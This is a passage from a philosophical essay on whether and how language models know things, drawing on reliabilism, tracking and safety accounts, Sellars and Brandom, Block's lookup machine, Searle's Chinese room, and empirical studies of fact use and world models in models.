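| The 5 days when the train moves | 0 | 4 |

Today is an ordinary day, and both are right. On Goldman's account both are also justified, since 95% is presumably reliable enough, Anna's memory is sound and she had good reason to believe the timetable. If the railway had moved the train to 14:20, Ben would probably have said 14:20, while Anna would have been wrong but still justified, even if she was standing under the board. Beddor (2026) explains in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that, for Goldman, a belief loses its justification if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. But Goldman does not require people to gather new evidence, such as by looking up at the board. If Anna had heard an announcement about altered trains and not thought to apply it to hers, she would have lost her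 justification.

Nozick's conditions distinguish the travellers even on an ordinary day. If the train were not leaving at 14:05, the most likely reason would be a late change, and Anna would still say 14:05. So although she is right, she does not know the departure time. Ben does, provided the board would have shown the change. But whether Anna knows depends on how the railway works. If it never changed departure times at short notice, the closest situation with a different departure time would be one with a different printed timetable. Anna would have memorised that timetable instead, so her belief would track the truth.

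Whether Anna's belief is safe depends on how close the railway came to moving the train. If a change was unlikely that morning, she could not easily have been wrong, so her belief may be safe even though it fails condition 3. If a controller nearly moved the train at noon, her belief is not safe. Ben's position is better but not perfect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who reads in 2009 that London will host the 2012 Olympics. A future in which the British economy collapses and the Games never happen may still count as a close possibility, because everything could have been the same when she read the paper. By the same reasoning, an engine failure at 14:04 could threaten Ben's belief as much as Anna's.

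The choice between tracking and safety also affects whether Ben knows what obviously follows from his other knowledge. If the train leaves at 14:05, then the board is not wrongly showing 14:05 for a train that has been moved to another time. But if the board *were* doing that, Ben would still believe it wasn't. So on Nozick's account Ben knows when the train leaves but does not know something that obviously follows from it. Nozick accepted this kind of result, but many philosophers think it is reason enough to reject his account. On the safety account Ben can know both, as long as a faulty board is a remote possibility. The safety account also handles mathematics better. There is no possible situation in which seven and five fail to make twelve, so condition 3 rules nothing out, but Pritchard can ask whether the same method might easily have led to a false belief about some other sum.

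Baumann argues that knowledge does not require safety either. In his example, two bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, each wear a perfect mask of the other's face. Frank sees a robber who looks like Nogood, but by a freak accident the mask slips and he sees that it is Gottit. Surely Frank now knows who the robber is. Yet he could easily have seen Nogood in the Gottit mask and believed, falsely, that he was looking at Gottit. A defender of safety can answer that only situations with a slipping mask are close enough to count. Baumann replies that the only reason anyone has given for drawing the line there is that it gives the desired verdict. Williamson would not be troubled by this, because he holds that judging which cases are similar enough already involves judging who knows. His position is consistent, but nobody can then use his version of safety to settle a disputed case.

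### Which process is being rated?

Anna's 95% is the success rate for memorised times for this train over these 100 days. The rate is zero on the days when the train's time changes, and it would be different again across every train in the country. Her belief this afternoon belongs to all of these groups. Goldman noticed this difficulty in 1979, and it is now called the generality problem.

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) is the best-known statement of the problem. Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. Only a *type* of process has a success rate, because the events in her eyes and brain happen only once. Those events belong to many types, including seeing, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). People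 are good at the first two and generally bad at the third. Until reliabilists choose a type, their theory doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman say a solution must follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts, and not rely on a disguised judgment about the quality of the evidence. Without a general principle, they argue, reliabilism resembles the theory that horses win races by being "the suitable type" of horse, with suitability decided after each race. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

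More recent work suggests that ordinary descriptions of belief-forming processes are less arbitrary than the objection implies. Beddor describes a study by the philosopher Martin Jönsson, who showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* in which a character reaches a conclusion, and asked how the character had come to believe it. For 12 of the 16 clips, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. In a second experiment, one group's ratings of how reliable the character's process was correlated strongly with another group's ratings of how justified the belief was. But people could agree on a verb and still disagree about the conditions under which to count successes, and the verdict on Anna depends on those conditions.

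The philosopher Jack Lyons draws on cognitive science instead. He defines the relevant type as the complete information-processing procedure behind the belief, together with the psychological variables that affect it, such as how the person divides her attention. For Smith, this would be something like recognising natural objects by sight, in a certain light, at a certain image size and with a certain amount of attention. This approach is principled, but nobody can yet fully describe the type for most beliefs.

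Safety theorists face the same problem, because they have to say what counts as the same method. The passenger's method seldom fails if it is reading station clocks in general, but it nearly always fails if it is reading this particular clock.

The problem is less serious for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. A hospital testing a language model on drug doses can choose the questions it cares about. Such a choice doesn't solve the problem for a theory of knowledge, because whether Smith knows there is a maple tree outside should not depend on which statistic somebody else finds useful.

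### Right without any idea why

Norman the clairvoyant and Mr Truetemp, with the thermometer in his head, are a problem for all three accounts. Both men form their beliefs by highly reliable processes. If the President were not in New York, Norman would not believe that he was, and if the temperature were 90 degrees, Truetemp would not think it was 104. Neither could easily have been wrong. Anyone who thinks that these men don't know therefore has to hold that knowledge requires more than a good link to the truth.

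Beddor sets out the dilemma BonJour uses to defend his verdict on Norman. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, that belief is irrational, because he has no evidence for it. If he doesn't believe he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to give up his belief about the President's whereabouts.

Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have evidence, and that it counts against him. If he had such a power, he would probably have noticed by now that his odd hunches kept turning out to be true, and he hasn't. Truetemp, similarly, knows that people cannot ordinarily tell the exact temperature without a thermometer. On this view, the two men go wrong by ignoring reasons for doubt, and they would not need positive reasons if those doubts were absent. Beddor tests the idea on Baby Norman, a clairvoyant infant who believes that his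 father is in the kitchen and is too young to have gathered any evidence about his powers. Beddor is inclined to say that the baby's belief is justified, and many people will at least agree that the baby is less open to criticism than the adult. But Goldman's reply requires reliabilists to explain counterevidence without assuming the notion of justification they set out to explain.

Lyons instead thinks the problem is where the two abilities came from. In his view, a belief reached without inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through some combination of learning and innate constraints, which an implanted thermometer did not. His example is an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance, and whose beliefs seem as well justified as those we get from sight. Beddor then imagines the alien's cousin, who was born without the power but gained an even better version from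 radioactive waste an hour after birth. It is hard to see why her beliefs should be any less justified.

Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge offers a different solution. Sosa is a leading virtue reliabilist, a school that locates reliability in the knower's abilities. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can hit the target by luck, if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back. A shot is "apt" when it hits *because* of the archer's skill, and animal knowledge is belief that is correct because of the believer's ability. Reflective knowledge also requires a sound view of where the belief came from and why that source can be trusted. Norman may have animal knowledge of where the President is, but he does not have reflective knowledge of it. Truetemp's case is less clear, since the skill arguably belongs to the surgeon who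 built the device.

The two kinds of knowledge also differ in practice. Suppose Truetemp's thermometer begins to read five degrees too high. His thoughts about the temperature will be wrong, and he will have no particular reason to check them. A man who knew that he had a thermometer in his head would know that it might drift and how to test it. He would be no more accurate than Truetemp while the thermometer worked, but he would be better able to notice an error.

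### Copied knowledge

Much of what a language model can state about the world is copied from what people have written. Copying, like memory, is only conditionally reliable, since a faithful copy of a mistake is also a mistake. Whether a model's answer meets Nozick's condition 3 depends on when the fact would have changed. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, the books would reflect that, and a model trained on them would answer "Lyon". But if France moves its capital next week, a model that has finished training and has no other source will still answer "Paris". Its answer depends only on what happened before the text was written, just as Anna's depends on the printed timetable.

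In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) calls an output answerable to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. Answerability is *derivative* when it comes from corrections people made in the past, such as a chemist repeating a bad measurement or an editor fixing a date, and the effects of those corrections survive in the trained model. It is *live* when a new mismatch can still affect the system's current output. The sentence "the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has live answerability if it comes from a calibrated instrument whose checks could expose an error. It is only weakly answerable if a model working from text alone writes it because such figures are common in laboratory reports.

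Being trained on human text is not enough to give a model even derivative answerability. A model trained on propaganda inherits the results of many revisions, but the propagandists made them to persuade their audience. Training against a program that checks answers does better, because the model is corrected according to whether its answers meet a separate standard. But those corrections end when training does. A model that learned arithmetic this way may add a column of figures perfectly and still have no way to tell whether today's figures are right.

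For these reasons Reynolds assesses what he calls an arrangement, which is the model together with whatever records, tools, sensors and human reviewers are active for a given task. An arrangement can detect and repair its own new errors, which he calls corrective control, only if it has five features on one connected path:

- information about the relevant fact reaches it;
- it can register a mismatch;
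- the check does not simply repeat the original error;
- the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response;
- the response can improve the output in time.

In one of Reynolds' examples, a monitor with its own standard detects that a thermometer has drifted and raises alerts, but the people in charge ignore them all. The readings stay wrong even though the first four features are present.

Reynolds predicts that each addition to a model will help mainly with tasks that need what it supplies. Retrieval, in which the system looks up documents before answering, should help with recent facts and with exact quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. Models working from text alone should often invent these, because training preserves general patterns better than particular records. Image input should help with recognising objects but not, in general, with calibrated measurement. Sampling several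 answers and choosing the most common one should make a model more consistent without adding new facts. An addition may also fail to supply what it is meant to. If a search tool returns last month's departures, Ben is back in Anna's position, though he may not realise it.

Reynolds's main proposed experiment uses two sets of medical questions. One set asks for recommendations that appear in guidelines or other records, and the other depends on a current observation or measurement of a particular patient. Retrieval should mostly help with the first set and a measuring tool with the second. It would count against the theory if retrieval alone helped about equally with both. A second experiment compares two checkers that are equally accurate on their own and have the same information. One comes from the same line of models as the system it checks, and the other was trained separately. Reynolds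 expects the checker that repeats fewer of the system's errors to be more useful.

The medical experiment could succeed without showing that the theory is needed. Anyone would expect records to help with questions about records, and Reynolds accepts that a simpler account, based only on how much relevant information a system has, could predict the same result. He therefore proposes a harder test, in which researchers would classify the additions and tasks in advance and then predict how well new combinations perform. The theory would have to predict this better than the simpler account, with no reclassification afterwards. If the simpler account did equally well, there would be no grounds for saying that the theory predicts anything extra. So far, Reynolds has tried the comparison only on simulated data, to check that the analysis can detect an advantage he built in and identify cases where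 the simpler account is enough. The experiments on real systems are still only proposals.

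## Using a fact in reasoning

A thermometer gives the right temperature, but on one influential view it doesn't know the temperature because it can't use it in reasoning. On this view, someone who knows a fact can draw conclusions from it, give reasons for it and notice when something else conflicts with it. Anyone who can do none of these things doesn't know the fact, however reliably they say the right words.

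### The parrot and the reporter

Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to say "That's red" whenever something red is in view, until the parrot is as accurate as a person. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that the American philosopher Robert Brandom has several times introduced his account of mind and language by asking how this parrot differs from the person.

In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom says that a parrot that says "That's red" and a person who reports it both reliably respond to red things differently from other things. He thinks observation requires some such tendency, but even a lump of iron has one, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others. The parrot doesn't grasp what its noise implies, and the noise means nothing to it, though a listener can draw conclusions from it, as from the needle of a gauge. The reporter understands that red things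 are coloured and not green, and that scarlet things are red. She can use "That's red" as a reason for saying something else, and she can look for a reason to support it if someone challenges her.

More training of the same kind would only make the parrot a better gauge. It still couldn't hold back when there was reason to, as John does in a story that Brandom retells. John works in a tie shop and is usually right about which ties are green and which are blue. Then the shop gets electric lights, and ties that he calls green turn out to be blue in daylight. He still feels inclined to say "green". A parrot with the same inclination would go on saying it, but John learns to say "It looks green", which doesn't commit him to the tie's being green. To do that, he has to connect his inclination with what he knows about the lighting and with what he and others saw outdoors.

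This account comes from Wilfrid Sellars, whose 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* places knowledge in "the logical space of reasons". For Jones's statement "This is green" to express knowledge, Sellars requires Jones himself to know that his saying so, in normal conditions, is a reliable sign of something green. It isn't enough that other people can infer from his words that something green is there. Norman the clairvoyant would not meet this requirement, because he has no idea whether his hunches are reliable.

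The requirement looks circular, because Jones could learn that his reports are reliable only by observing that green things were present when he made them, and that would take observational knowledge he doesn't yet have. Sellars answers that Jones only has to know *now* that those things were green. At the time, he may have said "green" out of habit, without knowing that they were. Once he has learned enough, he can remember those occasions and count them as evidence.

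### Children and animals

On Sellars' account, a small child who correctly says "green" knows nothing about the colour of what she sees until she has some idea of normal conditions and reliable signs. Yet most people would say that a two-year-old can know there are biscuits in the tin, and that a dog can know where its bowl is, though neither could defend the belief.

The objection works against the demand for reasons, but much less well against the demand for use. The two-year-old pushes a chair to the cupboard, protests when an adult tells her there are no biscuits, and searches elsewhere if the tin is empty. She acts on the fact and notices what conflicts with it. Similarly, Nour cannot say what convinced her that her host is racist, but she can turn down his next invitation because he is. Brandom's parrot does nothing comparable with "That's red", though a real parrot that used colour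 to pick out ripe fruit would be a different case. Brandom could reply that he is describing what it takes to make a claim, and that a toddler reaching for a tin isn't making one. But then his account covers only part of what people ordinarily call knowing.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a similar disagreement among philosophers about reasoning itself. Paul Boghossian holds that a person makes an inference only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. Critics think this makes reasoning too intellectual, because it excludes animals and much of what people do unconsciously. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum drop Boghossian's condition but require logical rules that operate on sentence-like representations. Buckner requires even less, since he thinks an animal can reason without sentences or formal logic, by comparing its situation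 with something like a mental map. A language model would meet this minimal standard if general procedures guided its steps, but not if it merely matched memorised outputs to memorised inputs.

### A machine that looks everything up

If knowing a fact includes using it, one test is to ask questions whose answers depend on it. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass every such test without reasoning.

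In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up recorded replies. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, and programmers record every one in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine randomly chooses a recorded conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. At each later turn, it does the same with conversations that match the whole exchange so far. A visitor could mention that the museum has moved, ask where to have lunch, and get a suitable answer. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

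Block argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. This definition is a refined version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Block's machine has this capacity but is not intelligent, so he concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Block argues that his counterexample works even though nobody could build it, because a definition has to hold in every logically possible case. It can't be built because there are too many possible conversations. Block takes 10¹⁵ as an arbitrary figure for the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

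That is a fair answer to someone defending a definition, but the size of the table matters a great deal to someone examining a real system. If no such table can exist, then a system's ability to cope with long and varied questioning is good evidence that it is doing something other than looking up whole conversations. One could also amend the definition to require sensible replies without an explosively large search, but Block points out that this concedes his main claim, since the new condition concerns what goes on inside the system.

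Millière and Buckner argue that language models are not literally machines of Block's kind. Models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only so much, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A more careful sceptic says models still only fill in gaps between memorised examples, and do badly when a task is unlike anything in their training data.

Block's table has no single entry for the museum's address. Thousands of its conversations mention the address, and changing one would leave the rest as they were, whereas a person who learns the new address will change many answers at once. Researchers can test whether a model's outputs depend on a stored fact in this way. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the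 board from its internal activity. When they altered the model's record of one square, its next move changed to fit the altered board. The model therefore uses what it has stored about the board, although later work suggests that its grasp of the game is patchy because it relies on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that even a complete account of a system's program could not show that the system understands anything. He began with software by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people infer that he didn't. Unlike Brandom's parrot, Schank's programs could draw such inferences, using stored information about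 restaurants.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a story in Chinese, some questions about it, and more Chinese writing that serves as background information. He follows rules written in English to choose which symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer running a program does, and he doesn't even know that the story is about a hamburger. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He accepts that a machine can think, because he regards the brain as a machine that does, but he attributes the brain's understanding to its physical causal powers.

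Searle's most important critics say that the man is just one component, and that the whole system of man, rules, paper and stored symbols understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

This reply is less decisive than it looks. The man gives the right answer when asked in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, but has no idea when asked in English. The memorised program can therefore use information that he can't use in English, and his own ignorance doesn't settle whether anything else in him understands. Searle considers whether he contains two subsystems, one for each language. He objects that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about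 which squiggle goes with which. He says his opponents are assuming that anything that gives right answers must understand, but they can fairly say that he is assuming the opposite. His point about reference is stronger, because the English speaker has a connection between the word and the food that the room seems to lack.

Block and Searle both describe good answers produced without understanding. Block objects to judging a system by its behaviour alone. He says that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it, so finding out how a system works might show that it is intelligent. Searle instead objects to judging by the program. Because he lets his opponents choose any program they like, no discovery about the program could change his mind.

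For someone who only wants good answers, Block's worry is more practical than Searle's. Suppose a doctor tells a model that a patient is allergic to penicillin and later asks it to suggest an antibiotic. A real lookup table would be incomplete, so it would fail if its makers had not foreseen this combination of facts. Searle's room would give the right answer, because Searle stipulates that it does.

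### Inert knowledge

People also fail to use what they know. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to do this would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. Without help, only 8–10% of students thought of it.

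In one experiment, 27 students first memorised three stories. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on any of the roads, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. The researchers told 12 of the students that one of the stories might help with the tumour problem, and 11 of them (92%) solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 (20%) did, and two of those three gave partial solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. The two groups had remembered the general's story about equally well, recalling 32 and 34 of its 43 points on average.

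Of the students who read only the general's story, 43% had solved the problem before the hint and 76% had solved it after the hint. Some of these students had started on the tumour problem before reading the story, and many of them still missed the connection. The groups were small, but the effect seems robust. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 experiments as finding that about 10% of people succeeded without a story and 30% with one, and that roughly another 50% succeeded after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped significantly. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that better performance with a hint shows that people have trouble retrieving the relevant information on their own.

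Alfred North Whitehead used the term *inert* for knowledge that people can state but don't apply, and thought that preventing it was the central problem of education. For example, a student may be able to produce a foreign word in an examination but not in conversation. One explanation is that people store what they learn along with the situation in which they learned it, so only similar situations bring it back. Gick and Holyoak suggest that memorising a story for a recall test may have focused their students on its details instead of its general idea.

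Anyone would say that the students who missed the connection knew what the general had done, so it is too strict to require that a person who knows a fact use it unprompted wherever it is relevant. Being able to use it once someone suggests it, as the students could, seems enough. Their problem differs from that of a person who can't recall a familiar name when asked for it, because nobody had asked the students about the general. An adviser with the students' problem may answer every direct question correctly and still fail to mention the one fact that mattered.

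A fact can also interfere with reasoning when it isn't relevant. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and Millière and Buckner report that language models show the same bias. Some models have a general internal procedure for judging whether an argument is valid, but their stored knowledge of the world can override it.

### Facts a model could recite but not use

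When a model is trained on real data, it is hard to tell whether it worked out an answer or the answer was in the data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models on five differently worded biographies of each person. The models could then give the birth date of almost every person and the correct subject of study for 98% of them.

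Next, the researchers trained the models to answer questions that depended on these facts about some of the people, and tested them on questions about others. One question was whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. Another compared the subjects two people had studied, using a "luckiness" score the researchers had invented for each of 100 subjects. Some models learned only to answer at once. Others also practised stating the relevant facts, as in "Communications; Music", before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

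| Question | People used in training | Guessing | Answering at once | Stating the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 |
| Even birth month? | 50,000 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Later birth month than another person? | 10,000 | 54.2 | 65.4 | 87.7 |
| Later birth month than another person? | 50,000 | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Luckier subject than another person? | 10,000 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 88.8 |
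| Luckier subject than another person? | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |

There are only twelve months, so 10,000 examples should be far more than enough to learn which are even-numbered. In a larger experiment, models that had to compare subjects without stating them still performed close to chance after 2.5 million examples. Extra practice at reciting the facts made little difference. Practice at stating the facts before answering helped only slightly, if at all, when the models then had to answer without stating them.

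Even simple retrieval could fail. Some models could give a full date such as "October 2, 1996" but not the year alone, apparently because they had to produce the month and day first. Models almost always failed at inverse search, naming a person from a description, which is consistent with the research on reversed questions.

When the models stated the facts first, their success depended almost entirely on getting those facts right. For the even-month question with 10,000 people, the model stated the correct month 91% of the time. If it always answered correctly in those cases and guessed in the rest, it would score 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 95.5%. It actually scored 94.2%.

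GPT-4 had the same weakness. In a shorter version of the paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report that it gave the correct birthday for 99% of 4,779 celebrities. When it had to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a celebrity was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two given numbers was even without writing the sum down, so arithmetic was not the obstacle.

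Allen-Zhu and Li call this weakness inherent to language models and contrast it with people's ability to do such tasks mentally. But a person working out whether October is an even month probably thinks "October" and then "ten" before answering. The models that had to answer at once could not write down an equivalent step. The experiments therefore show a limit on immediate answers, which were normal at the time.

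Today's leading models write out their reasoning before answering, which made the difference in these experiments. Calderon and colleagues found that this also helps models recall facts. Millière and Buckner report that models trained to do this consistently do better on reasoning tasks than ordinary language models, and can solve problems with many dependent steps that a model cannot solve in a single pass. Writing can even help a model answer a reversed question. GPT-4 found the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the text at the new number.

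However, a model's written steps are not always the reasons for its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is right. Some models even performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. A mathematical proof is an exception because the steps are the answer, and a reader can check each one. For most other questions, the presence of a relevant fact in the written reasoning is weaker evidence that the model used it. A better test is to change the fact and see whether the answer changes to match.

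## Belief, and whether language models know

A defence lawyer can recall every detail of her client's alibi, draw conclusions from it and notice when a witness contradicts it, while thinking that he made it up. If he really was at the cinema that night, she remembers a truth and reasons well with it, but she doesn't know that he was there because she doesn't believe it.

Examples like this make it seem obvious that knowing something requires believing it, and most epistemologists accept this requirement. If they are right, a language model that recalls a fact and uses it well may still not know it. It is harder to establish whether a model believes anything than whether it answers correctly, so it matters whether people can know things they don't believe.

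### The unconfident examinee

In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a student, Jean, who is certain he knows no English history. Asked for dates anyway, Jean gets many right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth, though he feels he is guessing. Radford thought Jean knew the date without believing it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory with, and Radford answered that perhaps it was clear.

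In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) tried to get past this stalemate by asking people outside philosophy. They replaced Jean with Kate, who has studied hard and recited the date to a friend a few hours before her exam. As she reaches the last question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, and no answer comes to mind. She decides she will have to guess and writes "1603".

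They also wrote four other stories. Ben reads that a bridge on his route is closed, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge while listening to music. Juliet, a professor, has excellent evidence that her student athletes are as capable as anyone, and says so, but keeps treating them as less intelligent. Jamie has just watched a film in which aliens hatch out of taps, and shouts at her friend not to turn one on. Tim angrily dismisses strong evidence that his wife is having an affair, yet grows anxious whenever she comes home late.

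The participants were passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison, who each read one story and answered one question in return for a candy bar. Thirty people answered each version. The table shows the percentage who said the character knew, or believed, the relevant fact.

| Story | Knows | Believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate and the date | 87 | 37 |
| Ben and the bridge | 67 | 50 |
| Juliet and the athletes | 63 | 23 |
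| Jamie and the tap | 83 | 30 |
| Tim and the affair | 87 | 67 |
| All five | 77 | 41 |

The difference was statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie. The researchers also asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 77% said yes. This result is awkward for them because "think" is the everyday word for believing. They suggest that people took the word to mean something like "suspect". For Ben, Juliet and Jamie, the answers about thinking were close to those about believing.

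Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the pattern with Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. Someone can know how to juggle six balls even if he drops them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet can act on her evidence about athletes but seldom does. On this view, Kate has the capacity to produce the date because studying left the right trace in her memory. Her panic interferes only with her tendency to produce it.

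### Does Kate believe it after all?

Rose and Schaffer (2012) argue in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* that Kate believes the date throughout. They distinguish occurrent belief, a thought someone is consciously endorsing, from dispositional belief, information available to the mind for endorsement. Knowledge can't require the occurrent kind, since people still know that seven and five make twelve while asleep. Kate's panic masks her dispositional belief, much as careful packing stops a glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

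Rose and Schaffer first confirmed the original result by asking each participant about both knowledge and belief. They then tested two new versions. In one, they explained that Kate might still believe the date in the sense of holding the information in her mind, even if she couldn't access it. In the other, they kept the belief question the same but first asked about Dave, who had studied as much as Kate and slept through the exam. Most people (83%) said that Dave believed the date while he was asleep.

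| Version of Kate's story | Participants | Knows and believes | Knows but doesn't believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | 29% | 51% |
| With belief explained | 46 | 61% | 20% |
| With Dave asleep | 53 | 47% | 19% |

Both changes had similar effects on Jamie's story. Rose and Schaffer conclude that ordinary speakers agree with the orthodox view once they have the right sense of "believe" in mind.

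The version that explains belief is weak evidence for this. Information that Kate holds in her mind but can't reach is close to what Calderon and colleagues call encoding, so people who said yes may have agreed only that the date was in her memory. If that is enough for belief, the belief requirement excludes very little, since the lawyer has the alibi in her memory too. Dave's version is better evidence because the question about Kate used the plain word "believe". Even in his version, 10 of the 35 people who said that Kate knew the date denied that she believed it.

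Juliet's case needed a different explanation. Rose and Schaffer suspected that people credit her with knowledge because they want to blame her, so they compared her with an absent-minded professor who thinks on reflection that it is Saturday but behaves as if it were Wednesday. While 76% of people said Juliet had the knowledge, 51% said the professor did, and the share ascribing belief rose from 19% for Juliet to 40% for the professor. Disapproval may well be part of the reason. But the professor's mistake is a harmless lapse, while Juliet's prejudice survives repeated evidence, and that difference could matter as much as the blame.

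Everyone in this debate agrees that the date is in Kate's memory, that it probably guided her answer, and that she has no confidence in it. They disagree about which of these facts "belief" refers to, and the same uncertainty makes it hard to say whether a language model believes its answers.

### Instrumental knowledge

The philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim proposed in 2024 that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which consists of certain abilities. They contrasted it with the "worldly" knowledge people have, and left open how much worldly knowledge a model could acquire.

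In January 2026 Paul gave an account of this kind, with steps that resemble the traditional analysis. For Paul, knowing something means having the information and being able to use it. The belief involved is instrumental, so it depends on how the information is used and does not require conscious conviction. Justification is reliable success in a given context.

Suppose a model answers "1603" to Kate's exam question. It possesses the information if its weights encode the date. It can use the information if, for example, it can work out that Elizabeth reigned for 44 years after coming to the throne in 1558. It is justified if it usually gets this sort of question right in similar settings.

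That last step is a version of reliabilism, so it has the same problem of deciding which successes to count. A model might be very accurate on the dates of English monarchs when a student asks politely, but inaccurate when the student insists on a wrong date. It would then know the date in one context and not in the other. This is not so odd, since Kate could have given the date confidently in the corridor ten minutes earlier.

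The account also implies that some simple machines have knowledge. A satellite navigation system possesses information about roads, uses it to plan routes and usually succeeds. Calling its knowledge "instrumental" makes this conclusion easier to accept, but many people will feel that the word "knowledge" no longer means much.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to the whole approach. A map does not know the way home, they write, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use these tools, but the tools have none because they have no destinations to reach or debts to pay. They argue that a language model likewise performs only its users' tasks, and that its answers are true and relevant only by its users' standards.

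They also deny that prediction could ever become knowledge of the world. Someone who sees the light on a wall turn green, then yellow, then red can learn to predict the next colour without any idea that a traffic light outside is producing it. In their view, people acquire the concept of a cause by acting and seeing what difference their actions make, which a system that only predicts cannot do.

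The comparison with a map mostly restates their conclusion. A map can't answer new questions, and somebody has to read it. Language models differ from maps in both respects, and those differences are why people wonder whether models know things. The argument about causes is stronger, but it applies only to some knowledge. Kate can know the date of Elizabeth's death without any experience of changing it. People also learn about causes from testimony, so somebody who has never touched a traffic light can read that one is responsible for the colours on the wall. Reinforcement learning also gives a model at least a limited way to learn from what it does.

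### Do models have a picture of the world?

Paul combines the proposal with the empirical premise that language models lack world models, which are internal representations of things, their properties and the causal relations between them. The proposal doesn't depend on this premise. If the premise is false, language models still have whatever instrumental knowledge their successes show, and they may have some worldly knowledge as well.

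Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, review much of the relevant evidence. Apart from the Othello experiment, they describe three findings that count against the premise:

- Gurnee and Tegmark found that the internal states of Llama-2 models, which had learned only from text, place cities and landmarks in an arrangement that matches real geography, and place events in order of time.
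- Researchers who traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found it combining separately stored facts to reach an answer. The same internal features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese.
- A small model trained on clock arithmetic first memorised its examples and later developed a general method, equivalent to adding angles around a circle.

Vafa and colleagues, however, found that models could do well on existing tests in games, navigation and logic puzzles even though their underlying picture of the task was far from coherent. GPT-4o and models of similar quality failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what two people know of a third person's birthday.

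So the flat claim that language models have no world models no longer looks tenable, though the world models researchers have found cover narrow areas and vary in quality. Most of these studies used models that are now old, and some give stronger evidence than others. Finding a map of cities in a model's internal states shows that the information is there in an orderly form, while the Othello experiment also showed that the model was using it.

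In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding argues from the internal structure of language models that they can have tacit knowledge in the sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990, although Davies himself denied that neural networks could. One of his conditions, causal systematicity, requires roughly that outputs that depend on the same information have a common internal cause. Block's table of recorded conversations would fail this condition because each conversation is a separate entry.

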